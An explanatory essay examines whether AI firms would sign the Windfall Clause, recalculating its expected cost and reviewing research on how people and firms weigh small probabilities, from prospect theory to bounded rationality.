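# How people and firms weigh unlikely outcomes, and whether AI firms would sign the Windfall Clause

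## The Windfall Clause and the argument that it costs firms little

The Windfall Clause is a proposed contract for companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). A company that signs it makes a binding promise to donate a rising share of its profits if they ever become extremely large relative to the world economy. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), written at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, sets out the proposal at length. A short conference version with the same title (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) appeared earlier.

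Companies don't usually promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. The argument that AI firms might sign the Windfall Clause is that the promise costs them little today, because the payment will probably never fall due, and if it does, it will be decades from now. Whether firms would see it that way depends partly on arithmetic and partly on psychology, since people often give small probabilities too much weight or ignore them entirely.

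### The proposal

The phrase "windfall clause" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The worry behind the Clause is that AI could replace much human labour while the profits go to the shareholders of a few firms in a few countries. A national tax on those profits would mostly benefit the taxing country's citizens, whereas donations under the Clause could go to people anywhere.

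A signatory is a firm that has agreed to the Clause. Gross world product (GWP) is the total yearly output of the world economy, and a windfall means yearly profits, before tax, of at least about 1% of GWP. What a signatory owes works like an income tax with brackets, except that the brackets move with the size of the world economy:

| Band of yearly profits, as a share of GWP | Share of the profits in that band that the firm donates |
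|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% |

A firm with profits equal to 2% of GWP would donate nothing on profits up to 0.1% of GWP, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of GWP, and 20% of profits above that. Its total donation would be 0.209% of GWP, or about a tenth of its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues offer these rates as an illustration and expect better ones to replace them. The 1% rate roughly matches what a typical large American company already gives to charity, and the 20% rate is just below the US federal corporate tax rate of 21%. O'Keefe and colleagues found no firm in history whose profits would have reached the 20% band.

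### Expected cost, time discounting and neglect

People use the word "discounting" for three separate operations, and the argument makes sense only if the reader distinguishes them. The first is multiplying a cost by the probability of having to pay it, which gives the expected cost. A 1% chance of owing $100 million has an expected cost of $1 million. The second is time discounting, which counts a future sum as worth less than the same sum today because money in hand can earn a return. At 10% a year, $1 million due in ten years is worth about $386,000 now. The third is neglect, which means treating the unlikely payment as if its probability were zero. A board that does this counts no cost, whether the payment would be $100 million or $100 billion.

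O'Keefe and colleagues use "discount" for both time and probability. After discounting a sum for time, they "further discount" it by 99% for the chance that the firm never earns a windfall. Their argument relies only on expected cost and time discounting, so it should persuade a firm that calculates both correctly. A firm that ignored the chance of a windfall might also sign, but it would sign almost any pledge that depended on one.

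Most people would pay extra to avoid a small risk of ruin, but firms may have reason to go by expected cost. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020), O'Keefe noted that much of corporate law encourages firms to be risk-neutral, which lets investors spread their bets over many firms as they like.

### The argument by premises

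Set out in steps, the case for signing runs as follows.

1. For any given firm, a windfall is improbable.
2. If a windfall comes, it will come in the distant future.
3. The expected present cost of the Clause is therefore small.
4. Signing brings goodwill, easier recruitment and lower political risk, and these are worth more than that cost.
5. So signing can be in a firm's own interest.

The benefits in step 4 are the ones companies usually claim for their charitable giving. On recruitment, O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study by Karine Nyborg and Tao Zhang in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. If even a fraction of that difference held for AI researchers, the savings would be large because their pay is very high. Lower political risk means a smaller chance that governments regulate, tax or seize the firm. The timing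 also favors signing, because the benefits begin that day and the payments come much later, if at all.

None of this measures how much the goodwill would be worth. Comparing the Clause's cost with what large companies already give away shows that firms could afford it, but leaves open whether the goodwill would be worth the expense. O'Keefe and colleagues call the claim that signing would pay "ultimately an empirical prediction", and they are "not very confident" that firms ought, all things considered, to adopt the Clause. There was little evidence from firms at that stage. In a 2019 talk, O'Keefe said that informal pitches at a few places had met "generally positive reactions".

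### The same premise in corporate law

The Clause's low expected cost also helps defend it against legal objections. Directors of an American company must act in its best interests, and a shareholder might object that giving away a tenth of the profits violates that duty. Courts in Delaware, where a large plurality of major American corporations are incorporated, require corporate gifts to be "reasonable". They use the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate giving, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. A signatory with a large windfall would exceed that limit.

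O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected value on the day the directors made it. Under the business judgment rule, American courts defer to informed and disinterested decisions that directors make in good faith, partly to stop judges from second-guessing them with hindsight. In a case about Tyson Foods, for example, a Delaware court held that a promised benefit should be valued by the cost of the risk at the time of the contract, rather than by what the company eventually paid. Courts have also been lenient about corporate gifts in general, and one approved a donation towards a museum for the chief executive's own art collection.

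Signing the Windfall Clause is like granting stock options. In 2005, a year in which Facebook was valued at $100 million, it granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options to buy shares at six cents each. He exercised them in 2012 and 2013 for a pre-tax gain of more than $5.3 billion. That would be absurd pay for running a $100 million company, yet nobody thinks the grant was improper, because the options had a modest value in 2005. Similarly, a firm that signs the Clause promises charity a sum that could turn out to be very large but has a modest value at the time of signing.

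The analogy is legally sound within limits, but it weakens the claim that the clause costs firms little. People accept options in place of salary because they value a small chance of an enormous gain, and shareholders give up whatever that chance is worth to the holder. O'Keefe and colleagues also concede that signing could breach directors' duties if windfall profits were imminent. The legal argument shows only that a firm may sign, not that it has a reason to, and O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that whether signing serves a firm's economic interest is "a separate question".

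### The $649 million example

To show how small the cost might be, O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when GWP is $268 trillion (all in 2010 dollars). The firm owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, and for simplicity they assume the firm owes that sum every year forever.

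The paper calculates the cost as of 2019. It assumes a 1% chance that the firm earns windfall profits, which it calls optimistic, and a discount rate of 10% a year, roughly what internet software firms pay for capital. If the windfall were certain, the promise would cost $64.9 billion in present value. At a 1% chance, the expected cost is $649 million. Gilead Sciences, a drug company and the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave $414 million that year (both figures are in 2010 dollars), so the Clause would cost about 60% more than one year of Gilead's giving.

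The formula mistakenly multiplies each payment by 0.9 for every year of waiting, when discounting at 10% means dividing by 1.1. Multiplying by 0.9 is equivalent to a discount rate of 11.1%, and the difference compounds over 41 years. Discounting correctly at 10% raises the cost to about $1.08 billion. The rate also needs adjusting for inflation, because companies normally quote their cost of capital with inflation included, while these payments are in constant dollars. Subtracting two percentage points from the rate for inflation raises the cost to about $2.8 billion.

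The comparison with Gilead, however, makes the Clause look too expensive. Gilead's $414 million was one year's giving, while the cost of the Clause is a single sum that covers all future years. At a 10% rate, $1.08 billion is equivalent to about $108 million a year, roughly a quarter of what Gilead gave. So the corrected figure still supports the conclusion that a big company could afford the promise.

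The date when payments begin affects the estimate far more than the slip does. If the same payments begin in 8 years instead of 41, still with a 1% probability, the expected present cost is about $25 billion.

| Payments begin after | Yearly discounting | Expected present cost at 1% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 41 years | multiply by 0.9 (the published formula) | $0.65 billion |
| 41 years | divide by 1.1 | $1.08 billion |
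| 41 years | divide by 1.08 (net of inflation) | $2.8 billion |
| 8 years | divide by 1.1 | $25 billion |

The cost was low, then, in large part because the windfall was far off. In the corrected example, the 1% chance of a windfall divides the cost by 100, and the 41-year wait divides it by another 50. An eight-year wait would divide it by only about two. For the cost to fall back to $1.08 billion with an eight-year wait, the probability would have to drop from 1% to about 0.04%, or one chance in 2,300. If anything, this understates the change, because $5 trillion would be a larger share of today's smaller world economy, so the firm would owe more.

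The year 2060 came from a survey of AI researchers led by Katja Grace, in which the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every economically relevant task was 2061. A median is a poor input for this calculation because discounting reduces early costs very little, so early dates dominate the expected present cost. The same survey gave a 10% chance that such machines would arrive within nine years, as O'Keefe and colleagues record in the conference version. If the overall probability of a windfall stays at 1% but a tenth of that probability falls eight years out, the cost rises from $1.08 billion to about $3.5 billion.

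### Profits against GWP in 2026

In 2018, only Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, had profits above 0.1% of GWP, according to the figures that O'Keefe and colleagues used. It made about $111 billion, or 0.129% of GWP. Apple came second with $59.5 billion, about 0.07%, and would have owed nothing under the clause.

World output has grown since then, to $118.4 trillion in 2025 according to the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World*. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projects $126.3 trillion for 2026. On that projection, the 1% rate begins at profits of about $126 billion and the 20% rate at about $1.26 trillion.

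Nvidia, which designs the chips on which many AI developers train and run their models, made a net profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, which ended on 25 October. That profit was about double the figure of a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Two quarters of such profit exceed 0.1% of a year's GWP, and four would bring $261 billion after tax, or 0.21%. The Clause counts profits before tax, and adding tax back at the full federal rate of 21% gives about $331 billion, or 0.26%.

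At least one company that depends on AI is therefore well inside the second band. If Nvidia had signed the Clause as drafted, it would now owe between $1.3 billion and $2 billion a year, several times Gilead's record gift, and it could no longer discount that sum for being unlikely. The payment would still be well under 1% of Nvidia's profits.

The windfall threshold is still four to five times Nvidia's present profits. Few firms keep doubling their profits, especially at this size, but two more years like the last one would take Nvidia's profits before tax to about 1% of GWP. Even if that is doubtful, it is hard to call it remote. Nvidia sells equipment to AI developers, so its success does not make a windfall likely for any particular developer of models. It does show that demand for AI can raise one firm's profits to this scale within a few years, so a board would probably want to revisit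 the assumptions of 1% and 41 years before signing.

### Objections

O'Keefe and colleagues give two reasons why the Clause could benefit the public greatly while costing firms little, even though large public gains would seem to require large payments from someone. First, some of the benefits, such as calmer politics and better norms among AI developers, would arrive even if no firm ever paid. Second, shareholders discount distant payments steeply, while the public has no reason to discount a fairer distribution of wealth and power at the same rate.

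The reply about time is sound, but it weakens as the windfall gets closer. At a discount rate of 10%, shareholders count a payment 41 years away at about a fiftieth of its amount, and a payment eight years away at about half. With a windfall eight years away, most of the gap between private cost and public benefit would have to come from something else, such as a dollar doing more for a poor person than for a rich one.

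The firms most likely to earn a windfall have the least reason to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that such a firm would not keep all its profits anyway, because mass unemployment and concentrated wealth would bring heavy pressure to tax or seize them. They add that a firm that had signed would at least get credit for generosity. This helps the firm only if governments accept the donation in place of the tax. Governments don't have to, because a private contract cannot override tax law, so a signatory could end up paying both.

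They still grant the main point, and conclude that "the clock is ticking": once a firm has a clear prospect of a windfall, the Clause becomes expensive and the firm becomes less likely to sign. O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that a signature is therefore, rationally speaking, mild evidence that a firm is not close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. The firms most willing to sign are thus the least likely to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest, as a possible remedy, letting firms with better prospects commit to smaller shares, which would make signing easier for the firms whose money the Clause is meant to reach.

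The last objection is that even if the arithmetic is right, the result is not small. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the Clause would barely reduce the incentive to innovate, because windfall profits are so unlikely that they make up very little of a signatory's present value. In a footnote to that claim, they cite contrary evidence from Robert Hall and Susan Woodward, and from Seth Levine and Jerry Neumann, on how skewed venture capital returns are. Investors in young companies expect most of them to return little and hope that a few will return enormous sums, so most of such a company's value can lie in its unlikely best outcomes.

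In their own example, a firm with $5 trillion of profits gives away 9.8% of them. If that outcome is less likely or further in the future, the Clause costs less, but the outcome is also worth less to shareholders, in the same proportion. The Clause still takes 9.8% of those profits, and it takes nearly a fifth if profits reach 10% of GWP.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest protecting new investors by paying the donation in shares that rank behind any shares the firm sells later. That would help a signatory raise money, but it leaves the cost with the existing owners, whose interests the directors must weigh when they decide whether to sign. The chance of a windfall may account for only a small part of an established company's value if its ordinary profits are large. But when investors finance a start-up mainly in the hope of a windfall, the Clause could take close to a tenth of what they are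 paying for, however small the probability.

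## How people weigh small probabilities

In the case for signing the Windfall Clause, a 1% chance of a payment counts as 1% of that payment. People often value small chances differently. In *Prospect Theory*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1979) asked 72 people to choose between a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning 5,000 Israeli pounds and a sure gain of 5. Both are worth 5 on average, but 72% took the gamble. When the same sums were losses, 83% preferred losing 5 for certain to a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000. The choices were hypothetical, and a typical family at the time had about 3,000 pounds a month to live on.

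The first choice is like buying a lottery ticket, and the second is like buying insurance. Neither a general dislike of risk nor a general taste for it would explain both choices. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people give a 1-in-1,000 chance more than a thousandth of the weight they give a certainty, which makes the unlikely prize more attractive and the unlikely loss more frightening.

### Values and decision weights

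Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky based on such choices, treats outcomes and probabilities separately. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, usually what they have now but sometimes what they expected to have. An unexpected tax deduction from a pay cheque feels like a loss, even though the worker is richer than the day before. A business owner who loses less than competitors in a slump may see a small loss as a gain.

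People weigh losses more than equal gains, which is called loss aversion. Most refuse an even bet to win or lose the same amount, and they dislike it more as the stakes rise. People also become less sensitive to changes as sums get larger, so the step from 100 to 200 matters more to them than the step from 1,100 to 1,200. Kahneman and Tversky offered a choice between a 25% chance of winning 6,000 and a gamble with a 25% chance of winning 4,000 and another 25% chance of winning 2,000, and 82% chose the second. When the same amounts were losses, 70% chose the 25% chance of losing 6,000.

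A decision weight then replaces the probability. People know that a fair coin lands heads half the time, yet they choose as if a 50% chance of winning counted for somewhat less than half. Overweighting therefore differs from overestimation, which is a mistaken belief about how likely something is. The 72 respondents knew that the chance was 1 in 1,000 because the question included that figure. Outside the laboratory, people may make both errors at once.

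The weights change fastest near impossibility and certainty. Kahneman and Tversky borrowed an example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser, in which a person must play Russian roulette but can pay to remove one bullet. Most people would pay much more to go from one bullet to none than from four to three, although both purchases lower the chance of death by the same amount (1/6).

### The formulas of 1992

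Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on these ideas. They recruited 25 graduate students and had each of them choose repeatedly between a gamble and a range of sure amounts, to find the sum that the student considered as good as the gamble. From the answers they estimated the value of a gain or loss *x*:

- for gains, v(x) = x^0.88
- for losses, v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88

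The exponent of 0.88 captures diminishing sensitivity: ten times the money is worth only about 7.6 times as much. The 2.25 is loss aversion. The decision weight for a probability *p* is

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

with c = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. All these figures are medians across the students. A gamble with one possible prize is worth w(p) × v(x). When there are several prizes, the 1992 version applies the formula to the chance of doing at least as well as each prize, and the weight of a prize is the difference it makes to that total. This stops the theory from ranking one gamble above another that is better in every respect, which the original version could do.

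For a 1% chance of a gain, with c = 0.61, p^c is 0.0603 and (1 − p)^c is 0.9939. They add up to 1.0542, which becomes 1.0903 when raised to the power 1/0.61. Dividing 0.0603 by 1.0903 gives a weight of about 0.055, or five and a half times the probability. The same steps with c = 0.69 give a weight of 0.040 for a 1% chance of a loss.

| Stated probability | Decision weight for a gain | Decision weight for a loss |
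|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 18.6% | 17.0% |
| 50% | 42.1% | 45.4% |
| 90% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| 99% | 91.2% | 94.5% |

People respond too little to differences between small chances. When the probability of a gain falls from 1% to 0.1%, a drop of 90%, the weight people give it falls by only about 75%.

The figures for 1% and below need some caution, because Tversky and Kahneman vouched for the formula only between 5% and 95%. In the few gambles they tested at 1%, the median student valued a chance of winning $200 at $10 and a chance of winning $400 at $12, when the expected values were $2 and $4. To avoid a 1% chance of losing the same sums, the median student would pay $3 and $14. All four amounts exceed the expected gain or loss, so the students did overweight a 1% chance, but the ratios of their answers to the expected amounts range from 1.5 to 5, and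 no smooth curve fits them well.

The weights and values together produce what Tversky and Kahneman called the fourfold pattern. People gamble on unlikely gains and insure against unlikely losses. When a gain is likely, they take a sure gain instead of gambling, and when a loss is likely, they gamble to avoid it. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies. When the chance was 10% or less, the students took the risk in 78% of choices about gains and avoided it in 80% of choices about losses.

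### Ignored or overweighted

The formulas leave out a stage of the original 1979 version of the theory that matters a great deal for rare events. In that stage, people edit a choice before they evaluate it. They sort the outcomes into gains and losses, merge identical ones, round off awkward numbers and discard options that are plainly worse. Rounding can turn a tiny probability into zero, and people then neglect the outcome instead of giving it any weight.

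If people don't discard an unlikely outcome during editing, they may give it far too much weight. Kahneman and Tversky suspected that there is a limit to how little weight people can give an outcome they consider at all. They concluded that "highly unlikely events are either ignored or overweighted". Tversky and Kahneman repeated the point in 1992, but their formula doesn't allow for unlikely events being ignored. As the probability shrinks, the formula overweights it by a larger factor. It gives a one-in-a-million chance of a gain about 220 times the weight its probability warrants, though many people would probably ignore such a chance.

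Prospect theory predicts that people will either exaggerate rare events or ignore them, but it doesn't specify which error a person will make. Someone who cites it only to show that people exaggerate remote risks leaves out the second error. Kahneman and Tversky admitted that their analysis of insurance and gambling fell "far short of a fully adequate account", partly because people sometimes ignore small chances of disaster altogether.

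### When people neglect and when they overweight

Both errors can appear in the same experiment. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had people bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1%. At that probability the expected loss was 4 cents, and the bids split into two groups, with some people bidding zero and others far more than 4 cents. When the experimenters raised the loss to $40, a similar split appeared and persisted through 50 rounds. An average of such bids would suggest that people moderately overweight small probabilities, though neither group did so.

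People remain split when the stakes are real. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes an insurance experiment with large sums and very small probabilities, in which many people would pay nothing and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the experimenters gave ambiguous odds instead of exact ones, fewer people paid nothing and the rest paid more. A remote risk may therefore be harder to dismiss when it has no agreed probability than when it has an exact one.

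One explanation for why people neglect unlikely risks is that they ignore any risk whose probability falls below some threshold. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) reports laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against likely small losses than against unlikely large ones, the reverse of what a cautious person should do. In *Neglecting Disaster*, Kunreuther and Pauly (2004) suggest that the threshold exists because finding out the true probability of a rare event takes effort. A homeowner with a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $50,000 has an expected loss of $5, which is too little to justify an afternoon of research. On this account, an insurer or regulator can reduce neglect by telling people the probability.

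The weight people give a small probability also depends on how they learn about it. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, compared 50 students who read the odds with 50 who had to learn them by sampling. The samplers pressed two buttons as often as they liked, saw the outcome of each press, and then made one choice that counted. When the choice was between 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of 32, 48% of the students who read the odds gambled, compared with 20% of the samplers. With losses, 64% of those who read the odds took a certain loss of 3 over a 10% chance of losing 32, compared with 28% of the samplers. The samplers chose as if they gave the rare event less weight than its probability warranted.

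Many of the students had never seen the rare outcome. The median student pressed the buttons about 15 times, or roughly seven times per button, and seven presses will miss a 10% outcome nearly half the time and a 1% outcome 93% of the time. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) examined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found that such small samples were the largest cause of the gap between choices based on description and choices based on experience. The gap didn't disappear when people saw a representative sample, however, so they must also treat the same information differently depending on whether they read it or experience it.

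Attention and memory likely affect how much weight people give to rare outcomes. In *A Cognitive Foundation for Perceiving Uncertainty*, Bohren, Hascher and colleagues (2024) showed people the returns of financial assets either all at once or one after another. People who saw the returns all at once leaned towards assets that usually did poorly but occasionally paid off enormously. When the same returns appeared in sequence, people strongly preferred assets that did better most of the time. The reversal was 40 percentage points, and the researchers could eliminate it by manipulating attention and memory. A rare outcome stands out when all the returns are visible, but people may forget it in a long sequence.

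Ordinary insurance customers show both errors. In *The Nature of Risk Preferences* (2013), Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues studied the deductibles that 4,170 American households chose for their car and home insurance. A deductible is the part of a claim that the customer pays, and many households paid a lot to keep theirs low. Their choices implied a weight of about 8% for a claim with a 2% probability and about 16% for one with a 10% probability. The 1992 formula gives similar weights, 6% and 17%, though it was estimated from only 25 students. But nobody told the households how likely a claim was, so some of this apparent overweighting could come from overestimating that probability.

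*Regulating Consumer Demand in Insurance Markets*, a legal overview, describes strong demand for low deductibles but split demand for catastrophe insurance, much like the split in the laboratory. One difference is that catastrophes are much rarer than dented cars. Another may be that customers have to think about making a claim when they pick a deductible, while homeowners can go for years without thinking about a flood.

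People are therefore more likely to overweight a small probability when descriptions are clear, displays are vivid or the odds are vague, and more likely to neglect it when it is tiny or their experience has been uneventful. These conditions affect how many people respond each way but don't determine what any one person will do. McClelland's bidders all faced the same 1% chance, yet some overweighted it and others neglected it.

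### What the weights measure

Psychologists and economists disagree about why people sometimes overweight small probabilities. If people do so because of their attitude to risk, they may stand by it on reflection, but if they are confused, better information or more time should reduce the overweighting.

Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, asked people to make a choice and say how sure they were that it was the best one for them. The less sure people were, the less their choices responded to the stated probabilities, and the closer they were to a middling answer. Making the problem more complicated had the same effect. In a column also titled *Cognitive uncertainty*, they suggest that people who don't quite understand a problem treat it as 50:50. Their example is Barack Obama, who heard estimates of between 30% and 95% for the chance that Osama bin Laden was in a compound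 in Pakistan, and called it a flip of the coin.

Hedging slightly towards 50:50 has a large effect on probabilities near 0% or 100%. Suppose a person gives nine tenths of the weight to the stated probability and one tenth to 50:50. A 1% chance then counts as 5.9%, close to the 5.5% of the 1992 formula, and a 99% chance counts as 94.1%. The hedging alone produces this pattern, without any special feeling about rare events. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) offers a similar explanation, in which the mind represents a probability imprecisely and corrects it towards what it expects. *Behavioral attenuation* (Enke, Graeber and colleagues, 2026) reports that this kind of uncertainty predicts weak responses in many other economic decisions, and that the weakness fades or disappears when the problem is easy.

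Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested whether people make the same errors when there is no risk. He showed people sets of 100 boxes, such as 10 holding $25 each and 90 empty. A lottery paid the contents of one box chosen at random, while a "mirror" paid the average of all the boxes, which in this example is $2.50 for certain. Valuing that mirror at any other amount is a mistake. Yet the 184 people in his main experiment overvalued mirrors with few full boxes and undervalued those with many. The fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who made larger errors with mirrors also departed further from expected value in lotteries, with a correlation of 0.68. Oprea concluded that much of what economists call probability weighting is a response to the difficulty of valuing something with many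 parts.

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity: Comment*, replied that the experiment had confused people. Three quarters of the participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among those who made none, the median person valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. On the research blog Data Colada, Simonsohn added that 21% of Oprea's participants had at least once valued a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. He also explained how careless answers can look like overweighting. On a scale that runs to $25, a random answer will usually be too high if the right answer is $2.50 and too low if it is $22.50.

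Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, pointed out that his critics had switched from means to medians. Even among people who made no comprehension errors, the average valuation of mirrors was wrong in the direction prospect theory predicts, and about three quarters of individual valuation errors were in that direction too. He argued that the comprehension questions were meant to train people, and that error rates fell as people worked through them. In a shorter *Reply to Data Colada*, he denied having rejected prospect theory, which has always described behavior and can still do so whatever the cause.

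The averages don't establish his interpretation, because careless answers on such a scale would also produce lopsided errors. Neither does the correlation, since a person who is careless with mirrors is probably careless with lotteries too. A choice between two options is a better test, because random answers would split near 50%. The 72% and 83% in Kahneman and Tversky's problems therefore can't be random noise, although they could still reflect a shared mistake. Newer evidence from two-option choices conflicts. Data Colada describes an experiment by George Wu in which people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones with lotteries but not with mirrors. Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people made nearly identical choices with lotteries and mirrors.

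The largest test so far supports the critics. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions, and checked whether each person understood that the riskless tasks involved no risk. Among those who did, the parallel between risky and riskless choices largely disappeared. One pattern they tested was the common ratio effect, which prospect theory explains with decision weights. In Kahneman and Tversky's version, people prefer a 90% chance of 3,000 to a 45% chance of 6,000, but prefer a 0.1% chance of 6,000 to a 0.2% chance of 3,000, although the larger prize is half as likely in both cases. This reversal remained strong in the risky tasks but was much weaker in the riskless ones.

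Bernheim and colleagues also question what low confidence means. People often reported it because they feared that a gamble would turn out badly or because they liked both options about equally, not because they thought they had chosen wrongly. In the risky tasks, less confident people responded more strongly to changes in the problem, the opposite of what one would expect from Enke and Graeber's account. Bernheim and colleagues did find that cognitive uncertainty weakened responses in the riskless tasks, and they don't rule out that it does so in other settings.

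The two explanations could both be true. *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026) models a person who values a gamble by its outcomes and then lowers that value for complexity, which grows as the possible outcomes become more dissimilar. An observer who sees only the person's choices would attribute the whole reduction to risk aversion, even though part of it comes from the effort of comparing dissimilar outcomes.

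It is unclear whether expertise removes overweighting. When Oprea repeated his experiment with 113 university students, more training and five times the incentives, the fourfold pattern shrank substantially in both lotteries and mirrors. This suggests that at least some of it was error. But his smallest probability was 10%, well above the range where people start ignoring outcomes.

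## How firms and their managers treat remote outcomes

Most experiments on small probabilities test people who decide alone, while a company's decision usually involves many people. O'Keefe and colleagues cite research in which people committed more to charity before they knew whether they would win money than winners gave afterwards, and they expect early promises to make firms more generous too. In one sentence, they concede that such studies "may not apply to firms as such" but say they can apply to the people who make a firm's decisions.

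For this step they cite, among other works, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), a Nobel lecture by the American social scientist Herbert Simon. The lecture is mainly about how organisations decide when they can't work everything out, and hardly at all about how they weigh probabilities. His work gives better grounds for expecting firms to neglect a windfall than to overweight it.

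### Bounded rationality

In the textbook model of choice, a decision-maker knows every option, can calculate what would follow from each, and can compare the results on a single scale. Simon thought no real organisation could do this. He proposed bounded rationality instead, in which people and organisations rely on simplified procedures because their information, attention and computing power are limited.

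Herbert Simon first saw how managers choose between outcomes they can't measure when he studied Milwaukee's public playgrounds in the 1930s. The two agencies that ran the playgrounds agreed on their purpose but kept arguing over whether to spend money on upkeep or on play supervisors. Nobody could measure what an extra dollar would achieve in either case, so each side pursued a more concrete goal. The public works administrator wanted a green space in a crowded city, and the recreation administrator wanted a place where children could play with adult guidance. In a later study, executives read the same description of a troubled company. Those from sales and accounting saw a sales problem, while those from manufacturing saw a problem of internal organisation.

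No department is responsible for a windfall decades away. The finance staff manage this year's cash and the lawyers handle current liabilities, so a remote contingency can go unexamined even if everyone at the firm is careful.

Simon also described satisficing, in which a decision-maker sets a standard for what is good enough and stops searching at the first option that meets it. The standard rises when good options are plentiful and falls when they are scarce. Suppose a board needs money and accepts the first offer with a tolerable price and conditions. It may never ask what that offer would cost if the firm's profits reached 1% of GWP. The possible windfall then doesn't influence the choice, even though no director has misjudged its probability or rounded it down to zero.

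Simon's evidence came mostly from case studies. He considered them "almost uniformly consistent" with his account, but admitted that nobody knew how to use them for a formal test. Procedures also differed between organisations and between situations within the same organisation. Bounded rationality therefore explains how a firm can overlook a remote outcome, but does not predict which outcomes a particular firm will overlook.

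It also explains why a firm wouldn't bring up the Windfall Clause better than it explains why a firm would agree to it. A board that has never thought about a windfall won't propose the Clause, but somebody has to ask the board to sign, and that request will draw its attention to the possibility of a windfall.

### Attention as a budget

A firm may neglect rare events even if it knows their exact probabilities. Máckowiak and Wiederholt (2011), in *Inattention to Rare Events*, model people who must plan for both normal times and a rare event but can process only a fixed amount of information. The more they think about either case, the smaller their expected mistake if it happens. Write *K* for the total amount of attention, *p* for a probability and *L* for the expected loss from acting without any thought. The best amount of attention to give the rare event is then

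K/2 + ¼ log₂(p_rare × L_rare / (p_normal × L_normal))

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Suppose that the rare event has a 1% probability and that unprepared mistakes are equally costly in both cases. With five units of attention (bits, in the model), the planner should spend about 0.8 on the rare event and 4.2 on normal times. With three units, the planner should spend nothing on the rare event.

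People who divide their attention in this way will be badly prepared for rare events. If normal times are a thousand times more likely than the rare event, and both get some attention, the expected loss from a wrong action is a thousand times larger in the rare event. Máckowiak and Wiederholt compare this to the Fukushima nuclear accident, where staff had to vent a reactor without electricity and the emergency manual didn't explain how. In the model, limited liability makes preparation worse, because people who won't bear all of a disastrous loss have less reason to plan for it.

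The part about limited liability doesn't apply to the Clause, since a signatory owes large sums only when it is rich enough to pay them. Under the model, attention should also rise with the stakes as well as with the probability, so a low probability alone doesn't justify ignoring a windfall altogether. If an unprepared mistake about the rare event cost 99 times as much as one in normal times, a 1% chance of the event would deserve as much thought as normal times. Signing the Clause could cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so even a very busy board has some reason to think about it.

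### What managers look at

There is some evidence that firms ignore remote disasters. *High Stakes Decision Making* (Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, 2002) reports that chemical companies considered an accident like the one at Bhopal, India, in 1984 too unlikely to think about. It also describes an experiment in which people evaluated risky managerial decisions and could ask for more information. Only 22% asked about probabilities. In another group, which received exact probabilities, fewer than 20% mentioned probability when they explained their thinking. Most of the research reviewed in the paper concerns individuals, though, and Kunreuther and his colleagues say only that they believe it is relevant to firms.

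People can take a remote risk more seriously when its probability is stated over a longer period. Kunreuther and colleagues report that managers are far more likely to take an earthquake seriously if told it has a 1-in-5 chance of striking during a plant's 25-year life than if told it has a 1-in-100 chance in any given year, though the two figures describe nearly the same risk. Similarly, a 1% chance of a windfall within 41 years, spread evenly, is about 1 in 4,000 a year, and a board might worry about the first figure but dismiss the second.

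March and Shapira (1987), in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, compared decision theory with studies of how managers think about risk. They concluded that managers are "quite insensitive" to estimates of probability. Performance targets strongly affected managers' decisions, and managers distinguished sharply between taking risks and gambling. In a later book, Shapira described executives who imagine scenarios instead of estimating probabilities.

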